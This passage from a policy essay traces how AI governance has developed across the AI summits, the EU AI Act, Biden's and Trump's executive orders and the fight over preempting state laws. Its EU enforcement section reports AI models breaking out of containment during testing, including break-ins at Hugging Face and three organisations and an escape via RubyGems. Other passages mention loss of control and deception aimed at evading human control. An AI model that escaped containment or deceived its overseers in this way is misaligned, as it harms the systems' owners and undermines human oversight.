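|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Joint research, an international scientific report, and plans for governments to help test models before release |
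| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers named help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight among severe risks | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below set limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | No warning of catastrophe, with safety as one aim among many | Very large investments and new work on public-interest and sustainable AI |
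| New Delhi, February 2026 | Safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes | Voluntary promises by companies to share data on how people use AI and to test systems in more languages |

None of these commitments was legally binding. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* notes that calls for binding international action after Bletchley largely gave way to voluntary approaches.

The Bletchley declaration, whose signatories included the United States and China, mentioned fairness, bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risk. But most of the meeting was about frontier models, and more than 100 campaign groups, unions and experts complained in an open letter that Sunak had shut out workers and communities that AI was already affecting. So AI ethics advocates asked for a wider agenda from the start.

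A wider agenda does not always weaken commitments on frontier AI. At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean hosts made innovation and inclusion shared goals alongside safety, yet companies made more specific promises there than at Bletchley or any other summit in the series. The safety frameworks they promised resemble those that California, New York and Illinois later required by law.

France made the larger change. Its organisers called the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave it five themes: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Campaigners had asked for some of these subjects, but not for the emphasis on investment. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France was planning the summit well before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so his victory can't explain the original agenda.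 President Emmanuel Macron had long promoted French start-ups, and France now had its own AI developer, Mistral. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, lobbied for lighter European rules. Kraus thinks lobbying by Mistral and much richer companies probably helped turn governments' attention away from risk.

The American and British governments both refused to sign the Paris statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. This gives some support to the fear that language associated with AI ethics drives away supporters. But the US vice president, JD Vance, also dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech, so he probably would not have signed a statement devoted to catastrophic risk either. The British government, by contrast, said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

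India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, moved the agenda further towards economic development and access to AI. Influence (2026), a British public relations magazine, headlined its monthly policy update with the summit's change of focus. India had an obvious reason for the change, since most countries have no frontier developers to regulate, and many care more about whether their citizens can afford AI or use it in their own languages. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, but it required very little of them.

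Similar changes took place at meetings outside the summit series. The G7 leaders never used the word "safety" in their 2025 statement on AI, according to Kraus, who also finds less emphasis on risk at NATO and the Munich Security Conference. Competition with China, industry pressure and AI's commercial success influenced all these meetings. The summits would probably have moved away from catastrophic risk even if their hosts had ignored every request from AI ethics advocates.

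### The institute that stopped working on bias

While the AI summits widened, Britain narrowed the work of its AI institute. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of funding, and the government said at first that it would study bias and misinformation as well as more extreme risks. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

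Kraus counts this as part of the retreat from safety, though he acknowledges that it may have been mostly rebranding. The new remit was hardly a retreat on catastrophic risk, since the institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also took on more work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so "security" covered more than catastrophic risk. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later and also dropped the word "safety".

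Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the British institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Constantin, the institute found that two OpenAI systems could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. It is also helping to develop technical standards for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

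Advocates of a narrow agenda could reasonably cite this record. By dropping its work on bias, the institute shed a subject that the Trump administration disliked and kept its work on the most serious risks. It is hard to know whether the change was necessary, because there is no comparable institute that kept the original remit. The change also did not guarantee access to American models. Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to keep pre-release access to the most powerful models.

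The institute also still lacks the legal power that Labour's original bill would have given it. As Byrne's committee pointed out, companies can withhold a new model or keep an incident secret, and the government cannot make them act when its safety assessment differs from theirs.

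## The EU AI Act: duties for frontier models inside a broad law

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest counterexample to the fear that broad bills weaken work on catastrophic risk. It covers hiring software, facial recognition, chatbots, deepfakes and copyright, and it places binding duties on the developers of frontier models. The bill was broad from the start, and legislators added the frontier duties during more than two years of negotiation.

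### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law on product safety and fundamental rights. It would have banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The duties depended on how people used a system, so the proposal had no duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many things.

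ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed the gap. TIME reports that the AI Now Institute, a research group usually associated with AI ethics, then published a paper with more than 50 signatories arguing that general-purpose AI "must not be exempt", partly because developers might violate people's privacy when collecting training data, which rules on later uses could not fix. The Future of Life Institute also lobbied to cover general-purpose AI, so both camps wanted this expansion of the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed rules that would apply to foundation models, the usual name then for large general-purpose models, regardless of how they were used.

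That November, with talks between the Parliament and national governments almost finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed legal duties for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Under their proposal, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, developers would have published data sheets about their models, including the results of bias studies, and had some leeway over penalties. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, say that the governments wanted to spare their own AI companies, which included Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

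The frontier duties now endangered the clauses that other partners wanted, and Leicht would expect those partners to give up the duties to save the rest of the law. Amnesty International did not suggest that. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Amnesty's head, Agnès Callamard, told the three governments not to jeopardise the Act by giving in to the technology industry. But she was mainly defending human rights protections, and Amnesty never had to choose between those and the rules for models.

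The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the regulation overall, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains. Negotiators reached a deal in December. The frontier duties had become somewhat weaker because governments wanted to burden companies less, much as in California and New York, and not because of a bias clause.

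### What the Act requires of the largest models

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold.

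The Act partly addresses Leicht's worry that thresholds go out of date. Developers can argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can adjust the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and it says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties:

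- Evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The second duty holds companies to an outside standard, because the AI Office can decide that a company has not reduced a risk enough. Every American state bill with such a standard for frontier models either failed or had the standard removed before the bill took effect. The EU's standard took effect in August 2025 as part of a very broad law.

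### The Code of Practice and the risks that became optional

The Act's definition of systemic risk extends to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code with hundreds of participants from industry, universities and civil society, and had to turn the Act's definition into a list of things to check. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk.

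The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, objected that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The third draft, in March 2025, went further, requiring companies to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to an optional list that also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democracy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

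The dispute was partly about whether a risk counts as systemic only if a model's advanced capabilities cause it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by adopting this test. Discrimination hardly qualifies under it, because a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. The drafters had some basis for their reading, since the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities. But the Act's explanatory text also lists harmful bias and discrimination, and its definition of systemic risk takes account of a model's reach. If thousands of companies build on a biased model, it can do widespread harm even if its bias is unrelated to how advanced it is.

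Other groups joined the protest. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, told the Commission that the code was abandoning fundamental rights and protections for children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had sat on three of the working groups, said the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

The final code, published in July 2025, kept the same four compulsory risks. Signatories must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion to conclude that it does not. The code cannot change the Act, so the Commission still lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers must address.

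AI safety advocates who fear broad laws are right that topics compete for space in them. In this case, though, the harms AI ethics advocates care about most lost out. Specialists also fought over this after the law had passed, so it mattered little that few voters press for action on catastrophic risk.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final version appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

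| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for separate high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
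| Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules applied. The changes brought AI ethics advocates some gains as well as losses. Besides the new bans, companies got a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

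Colorado lawmakers also postponed rules that bound many employers, lenders and hospitals. The EU's delay, however, did not affect the frontier duties. The Act gave its parts separate start dates, so legislators could postpone one without changing another. Advocates who put frontier duties into a package bill could ask for separate start dates too, which would protect those duties from some of the delays that a shared statute can cause.

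### The first uses of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

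The Commission used these powers for the first time in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

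One office therefore has to enforce rules on several subjects with a small staff. Before its enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Britain's AI institute is larger but has no comparable legal powers. The EU figures are consistent with the worry that a broad law spreads resources thinly, but they don't show that staff assigned to other subjects would otherwise have worked on frontier models.

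Both camps have a role in enforcement. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts includes Bengio and Brundage (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected the deputy director of CDT's European branch as one of its two co-chairs in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The hardest enforcement question so far concerns incidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had broken into three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds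 second regular meeting* reports that the Commission has since asked about every case in which a model breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

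The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation", built around placing things on the market, and said there was no consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing.

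If the companies win that argument, the frontier duties will have a gap before a model's release, because they are part of a law built on product rules. Product rules can reasonably wait until a toaster is sold, but a frontier model can break into other people's systems while its developer is still testing it. By contrast, California's SB 53, which covers only frontier models, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. Putting frontier duties in a broader law can therefore weaken them even when nobody is trying to.

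Weak enforcement could be a larger problem than the gap. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape, in May, involving the software repository RubyGems. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told her that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. In November, three AI safety organisations and two members of the Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full and to build the capacity to check what companies say about themselves.

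### Whether the duties needed the broad law

The EU would probably not have comparable duties for frontier models in 2026 without the broad Act. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, and in 2021 it had seen no need for rules on general-purpose models. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. A separate bill on frontier models proposed after ChatGPT would probably still have been under negotiation in early 2025, when the Paris summit turned to investment. By November 2025 the Commission was trying to simplify its existing rules.

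The voting rules also made it useful to put duties for frontier models in a broad law. National governments usually approve EU laws with at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block one. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so they needed only one more government. They would have lost little by blocking a bill that covered only frontier models, but blocking the AI Act would have thrown away years of work on a law they otherwise largely accepted. This gave the Parliament leverage to keep some duties for models.

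A short, separate bill on frontier models might have passed quickly, with clearer rules for models still in testing. ChatGPT had made governments pay attention to frontier models, and many of them signed the Bletchley declaration in the same month as the three-country revolt. But the three governments objected mainly to the duties themselves, and a separate bill would have offered them little in return for accepting those duties.

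### How American conditions differ

Advocates are much better off adding their proposals to broad legislation that is already advancing than having to start their own. AI safety advocates in Europe could work within a law that the Commission and the Parliament already backed. The United States has no broad federal AI law, so sponsors of package bills in Congress have to build a majority from scratch.

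Opposition in the EU also did not follow party lines. In November 2023, Germany had a centre-left chancellor, France a centrist president and Italy a right-wing prime minister, and all three were worried about their national companies. The issue therefore had little chance to become associated with one party, so the Act is poor evidence about whether that would happen in Washington.

Most frontier developers are American, so European governments had fewer local jobs and donors to protect than Newsom did, though even one promising company can influence a government, as Mistral did. The Act also offered companies a single set of rules across 27 countries. In the United States, a federal law could offer something similar only by preempting state laws that many AI ethics and AI safety advocates want to keep.

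## Biden's executive order and the charge of "woke AI"

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the easiest example to cite for the claim that broad coalitions make work on catastrophic risk look partisan. The order combined duties for frontier developers with sections on civil rights, workers and immigration. The Republican Party promised to repeal it, saying it imposed left-wing ideas, and Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. But industry figures had also attacked the frontier duties themselves. In 2026, after a new model proved unusually good at hacking, Trump's administration returned to testing frontier models.

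### What Biden ordered

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, sets out the duties for frontier models in section 4. Using the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training very powerful models, how they protected those models from theft, and what their safety tests found. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. For models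 trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to disclose any tests of whether a model could copy itself, exploit software flaws or help people make biological weapons. The order's definition of a dangerous model also included one that could escape human control through deception, so the order covered loss of control.

The rest of the order covered a much wider set of issues. Biden asked for faster visas for AI experts, principles to protect employees whose bosses use AI, guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening, and a report on AI in policing and sentencing. He also asked the Energy Department for AI tools to fight climate change.

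Most of these other sections required agencies to write guidance, hold meetings or produce reports. The order's most direct requirement for private companies was to report large training runs, so anyone who objected only to burdens on business had more reason to dislike the frontier AI provisions than the civil rights ones.

Biden needed no votes in Congress to issue the order, so nobody had to bargain for its breadth. The civil rights part of his policy was also the older one. The order built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a February 2023 order on racial equity, so it is more accurate to say that Biden added duties for frontier AI to an equity agenda than the reverse. The two parts also overlapped slightly. Companies had to report the results of adversarial testing, or "red-teaming", which the order defined as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs",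 so a hostile reader could find concern about bias in the safety provisions too.

### The promise to repeal it

The Republican platform of July 2024 called for repealing Biden's order on the grounds that it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people developing AI. The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", according to Fortune (2024). The second objection applies the partisan label that some AI safety advocates fear, but the platform didn't specify which ideas were left-wing, and the objection about innovation was unrelated to them.

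Industry figures had focused on the first. In December 2023 the investor Ben Horowitz criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", which TIME reads as a reference to the order's computing thresholds (FLOPs are computing operations). He said his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support candidates who agreed and oppose those who didn't. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained of complex burdens on small businesses. This complaint fit the reporting duty poorly, since the duty started at 10^26 operations, though other sections of the order might have led to rules for smaller firms. In June 2024 Trump said that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million.

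A Senate vote that summer shows that Republicans could treat bias and frontier testing separately. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of the bill's three named sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Todd Young, were Republicans (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*, 2024). Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that it would write "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law. MeriTalk reports that he cited as evidence a NIST document that listed misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of historical biases among the risks of generative AI.

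Cruz's complaint is close to what the theory of partisan coding predicts, because he used NIST's work on bias to discredit an institute that also tested for weapons risks. But the committee dealt with the complaint by adopting a Cruz amendment, which would have stopped agencies from issuing rules or guidance that called for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way", and then approved the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer. The institute's work was voluntary for companies, which probably made their support easier to get. The bill never became law.

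Trump revoked Biden's order, along with several others, on 20 January 2025 (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*). Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to find and undo anything done under the old order that hindered American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). The accompanying fact sheet again gave the other reason for the change, that Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies". Many observers had expected the anti-bias provisions to get the closest scrutiny, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025).

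### What the administration dropped and what it kept

The AI Safety Institute outlived the order, but at first it seemed unlikely to survive. In February 2025 its director left, and none of its staff went to the Paris summit. That month Fortune (2025) described the institute as effectively finished, because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

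In early March, NIST sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. Biometric Update reports that the agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) adds that NIST told partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The same week, Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, requested the institute's records from the Biden years, using search terms that included "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The group was looking for evidence of censorship, whereas AI safety advocates valued the institute mainly for its work on dangerous capabilities.

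In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike the British institute's new name, this one didn't include "security", but the centre kept working on risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

Trump's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, according to Brookings, but it also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and told an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order stopped agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which it identified with diversity programmes, critical race theory and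 "transgenderism". It described these as "an existential threat to reliable AI" (Michigan Public, 2025), whereas AI safety advocates normally use "existential threat" to mean the danger that AI poses to humanity.

How each part of Biden's policy changed seems to depend partly on whether it dealt with bias or equity and whether it imposed requirements on companies.

| Part of Biden's policy | About bias or equity? | Binding on companies? | What Trump's administration did |
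|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs | Barely | Yes | Revoked the order that required them |
| Civil rights guidance on hiring, housing and benefits | Yes | Mostly indirectly | Revoked the order that called for it |
| References to misinformation and diversity in NIST's risk guide | Yes | No | Told NIST to remove them |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | No | No, companies took part by agreement | Kept them under a new name |

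The only part of the order that survived was non-binding and unrelated to bias. The Trump administration seems to have dropped anything that was either binding or about bias. The reporting duties were binding, so they would probably have been dropped even if Biden had issued them in a separate order.

### How much the bias provisions mattered

Trump's replacement order is good evidence that the civil rights sections did not cause the repeal of the frontier duties. If he had objected only to those sections, he could have kept the reporting duties in the new order, but he did not. Even if the original order had been limited to frontier models, the fact that Biden issued it would have seriously hurt its chances of surviving in January 2025.

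Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the way Biden acted more than what he ordered. Thierer thinks a 110-page order issued without Congress "quickly politicized this issue" and ended the growing cooperation between the parties on AI legislation (R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*). Nine months after the order, a Senate committee approved a bill with sponsors from both parties, which suggests that some cooperation survived. But if Thierer is even partly right, the problem for AI safety advocates was relying on one president, and a narrower order would not have solved it.

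The bias provisions probably damaged the name "AI safety" more than the testing. A year after the warning that conservatives might come to hear the term as "woke AI", NIST was removing it together with "AI fairness", as though the two belonged to one programme. This also hindered the testing, because an institute that has to change its name and justify its old emails has less time to test models. The order's breadth had won it support among AI ethics advocates such as Kak, of the AI Now Institute, who had called it one of the biggest achievements in AI policy in a decade, but these supporters could not protect it from Trump.

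Not every Republican dismissed broad AI safety work as "woke". In September 2025, two months after the order on "woke AI", the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require testing of advanced AI systems at the Energy Department. Developers could not have deployed a system until they complied. The programme was to track dangers including loss of control and scheming by AI systems, as well as the erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Hawley was willing to combine catastrophic risk with workers' interests, but he described the non-catastrophic harms in terms of liberties and jobs, not discrimination.

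### Mythos and the return of government testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking ability also influenced legislators in Illinois. According to Bullock, Trump's officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. After the announcement, some of them talked about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring approval before a model's release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

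A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration. Trump withdrew an earlier draft order because of concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Nobody in that debate was defending rules on bias, but the objection about burdens on industry came up again even though the only subject was hacking.

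Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
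4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for companies, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Biden's order, by contrast, made reporting mandatory, and its requirements covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control as well as hacking. Trump's tests cover only hacking, and his order does not contain the word "safety". Days earlier, NIST had renamed the consortium of outside organisations attached to the old institute, saying that the consortium would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption" (The National, 2026).

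The voluntary approach was the administration's only policy for ten days. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched off both Claude Fable 5, which was already public, and Claude Mythos 5. The government did not publish its letter (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime that relies on powers not designed for AI and gives the company no due process.

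Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after his department reassessed the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reports.

For those 18 days, an administration that had called Biden's rules unnecessarily burdensome imposed a much heavier burden than Biden had. His order required companies to tell the government about their models, but it gave nobody the power to take a model off the market.

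### The hacking or the word "security"

AI safety advocates who favour a narrow message could claim this turn as a success. They could argue that once the administration had removed bias and fairness from the subject and "safety" had become "security", a Republican government could act on frontier models without feeling it was adopting left-wing policy.

The timing does not fit that account very well. A security argument for testing had been available since 2023. Biden based the reporting duties he imposed on a national defence law, and his definition of a dangerous model covered those that could automatically find and exploit software flaws, much the same ability that alarmed officials in 2026. The security label had also been in place since the Action Plan of July 2025, yet the administration showed little urgency for the next nine months. The difference in April was that a company had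 built a model with this ability. Mondaq also says the arrival of such models prompted the order.

In 2025, the companies warned that their models might help novices build biological weapons. This was at least as serious a security issue as hacking, but the warnings led to no comparable order. This may be because the companies reported a possibility that their tests had failed to rule out, whereas officials could see what Mythos did to software. Hacking also threatens the government's own computers.

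The security label did influence the form of the response, which helps explain why the National Security Agency decides which models are covered and why the tests leave out both bias and loss of control. For AI safety advocates, this is a real drawback of the narrow message, because a government that treats AI only as a problem of hackers and foreign rivals may not look for systems that act against their own developers.

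No one can know whether the administration would have reacted to Mythos in the same way if CAISI had still been working on fairness under its old name. Some officials might have distrusted its advice. But any administration would find it hard to ignore a model that can break into banks and government networks, and the export controls suggest that officials were frightened enough to set aside their much stronger objection to burdening industry.

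The administration's actions in June are better explained by a dislike of burdens on industry than by a dislike of left-wing ideas. In the order of 2 June, the White House credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the order does not mention bias. The heaviest burden the administration imposed, the export controls, lasted less than three weeks.

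## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

The Trump administration objected to state AI laws as well as to Biden's rules. In 2025 and 2026 its allies in Congress tried three times to override those laws through a larger bill, and none had succeeded by early December 2026. The Senate rejected the first attempt 99–1, the clearest victory so far for a broad coalition on AI. That vote helped protect state laws on frontier AI that most of the coalition never mentioned. The coalition's members have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should do instead.

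### A ten-year moratorium in a budget bill

Adam Thierer, the critic of Biden's order, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). The next year Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed adding one to President Trump's tax and spending bill, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The House passed a version that banned state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it with federal rules.

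A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban on state AI regulation into a condition for funding. States could use a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*). The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this version (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

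Opponents also warned that the condition's wording put a $42 billion federal broadband programme at risk, as well as the new fund, so even a governor with little interest in AI had a reason to object. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says that Cruz's decision to link the moratorium to broadband money "backfired".

### Many reasons for the same vote

Democrats on the Commerce Committee, led by Maria Cantwell, publicised how varied the opposition was. They collected statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and a sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. A third collection, *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, covered a later version of the text. The groups wanted to protect different things:

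- *Child-safety groups* wanted to keep state protections against social media and chatbots. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability.
- *State officials* defended their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors objected that Congress was taking away the states' right to regulate AI without a public debate, and 40 attorneys general said the ban would affect hundreds of existing and proposed laws.
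- *Consumer and civil rights groups* feared that people would have no remedy when an automated system harmed them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gave the example of a system that denies someone life-saving health care.
- *Artists* had an interest in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. Nashville's country music industry had championed the law.
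- *Unions* wanted states to be able to protect jobs. The dockworkers' union warned about automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals.

Groups that work on AI safety often used their partners' arguments. Encode, a sponsor of California's frontier bills, wrote about deepfake pornography and fraud. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned that a later version of the preemption proposal endangered child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an argument closer to the case for frontier rules. He argued that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that ten years without state action or a national policy was too long.

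Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer concerned mainly about catastrophic risk, welcomed the result but disliked the debate. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, he says people almost never mentioned catastrophic risk aloud, though he presumes it influenced some of them in the background. He slightly overstates its absence. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas non-profit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax about conservatives' past warnings that AI could go "rogue", and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. But such warnings were a small part of a campaign about children, consumers and states' rights.

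### The compromise that left out frontier laws

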